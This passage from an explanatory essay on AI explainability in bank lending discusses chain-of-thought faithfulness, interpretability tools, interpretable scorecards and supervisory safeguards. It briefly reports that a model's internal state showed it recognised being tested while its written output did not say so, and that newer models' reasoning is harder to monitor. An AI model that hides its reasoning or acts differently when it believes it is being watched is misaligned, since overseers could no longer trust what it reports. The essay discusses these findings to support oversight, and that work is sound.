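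Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about complicated plans than about simple influences, and discrimination in lending is often a simple influence. A chatbot would need no extra reasoning steps to advise people differently because of their names, and its written reasoning might mention only income and debt. The bank would learn more from the test in its explainability plan, which changes only the name.

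Evidence from this year suggests that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A rule that accepted a chain of thought as an explanation could therefore become weaker with each new model, even if the rule stayed the same and everyone followed it.

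### Looking inside the model

Another approach, *mechanistic interpretability*, is to study a network's internal activity directly and try to work out which parts do what. Its most ambitious aim was a complete account of how a model works. That account would show which of several conflicting explanations was correct.

Two of the leading groups have moved away from that aim. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had switched from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult and developers need help investigating misbehaviour now.

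The most promising tool for that work turns a model's internal activity into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which one copy of a model learns to describe in words the long list of numbers that represents the model's state at one moment. A second copy learns to rebuild the numbers from the description. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have carried information about them.

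Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this method to find cases where the model's internal state indicated that it was being tested but its written output did not mention this. They backed up these findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward true descriptions. A sentence could contain a false detail that the second copy had learned to ignore.

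Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They also require access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents a model through an online service can't use them and would have to rely on what its supplier chose to report.

Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, offers the working hypothesis that networks have seemed hard to read because of flaws in the design of an early image model and weak tools for studying it. This challenges the common explanation that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons when they run out of room. Almost none of the neurons in the early model's last layer were easy to interpret, but ordinary design improvements raise that figure to 99–100%.

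Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would still leave a bank far from a usable letter. Someone would have to find the few neurons, out of a very large number, that led to one applicant's refusal, and show that they had not missed any.

### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks organisations should not rely on post hoc explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argues that these explanations must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation matches the model for 90% of applicants, the other 10% receive a false account, and no applicant can tell which group they are in.

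Rudin argues that black boxes often have little or no advantage in accuracy, the usual reason for defending them, when the data are tables of meaningful facts such as income and debt. Her best-known example is a short rule that predicts about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences.

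A lawyer reading that rule can immediately see that it treats young men more harshly than young women, and can object. Interpretable models can still be unfair, but their unfairness is easier to find.

The argument is weaker for photographs and free text, where simple models usually do much worse. For example, nobody knows how to write a scorecard for the passport check. A bank should also limit its expectations, because in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments people who could read the formula were no better at noticing its mistakes. This result doesn't contradict Rudin's main claim, which is that the explanation will be true. Getting officers to use it well is a separate problem that the bank would have with any model.

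Rudin suggests a legal rule forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone selling a black box to report the accuracy of the best interpretable alternative. The bank could make this comparison before buying a neural network by fitting a scorecard to the same records.

Someone would have to decide how large a difference in accuracy justifies using the black box. If the network were right about 90.5% of borrowers and the scorecard about 90%, the network would get 50 more decisions right in every 10,000. The bank might think that gain is enough, but an applicant who could get no reliable reason for her refusal might disagree. The rule would also need an independent check on the comparison, because a vendor could easily make its product look better by building a poor scorecard.

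### Testing and oversight in place of explanation

Financial supervisors face the same choice, because they want banks to understand their models but also to use models that predict losses well. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem in *Managing explanations*, written for the Financial Stability Institute, a body within the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors. They find existing explanation techniques useful but sometimes inaccurate, unstable or misleading. They also note that many supervisory guidelines never mention explainability, although their requirements on documentation, validation and independent review assume that somebody can explain the model.

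They propose letting banks trade some explainability for better performance, provided the banks assess the risks and put safeguards in place. When a bank uses a model to calculate how much capital it must hold against losses, a supervisor could restrict complex models to certain kinds of loan or set a minimum for the result. If the standard formula required £100 million and the minimum was 70% of that, the bank would have to hold at least £70 million, even if its model produced a lower figure.

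A floor of this kind limits the damage from a bad model without anyone having to understand the model. Testing can do something similar. A supervisor can check whether a lending model underestimates risk, or refuses one group more often than another with similar finances, by comparing its predictions with what happened across thousands of loans. For these purposes, good tests may be better evidence than an explanation, because nobody has to choose which explanation to believe.

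Human oversight is a more doubtful substitute, because the reliance experiments show that reviewers often accept wrong outputs, and sometimes accept more of them when they see an explanation. In the invented example at the start, officers rejected only eight of the 20 wrong predictions without an explanation, and four with one. A rule that allows an opaque model because an officer reviews every refusal should therefore require the bank to measure how often officers catch wrong outputs and report the result. The bank could use the planted errors from its explainability plan for this test.

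None of these safeguards helps the applicant. A capital floor protects the bank's depositors, and she can't tell from a very low average error rate whether the bank used the wrong debt figure for her. She needs enough information to find a mistake or contest the decision, and she can't get that from tests on other people's files.

A rule could require the bank to give her a counterfactual explanation, such as the debt ratio at which she would have passed. The bank can check this explanation on any model, even an opaque one, by running the model again, so it doesn't need a post hoc method to rank the reasons. The bank could still choose which change to mention and leave out the one that would embarrass it. To prevent this, the rule could require the bank to report the smallest sufficient change in each factor. A letter about her debts would then also have to tell her that 13 years in the same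 job would have been enough.
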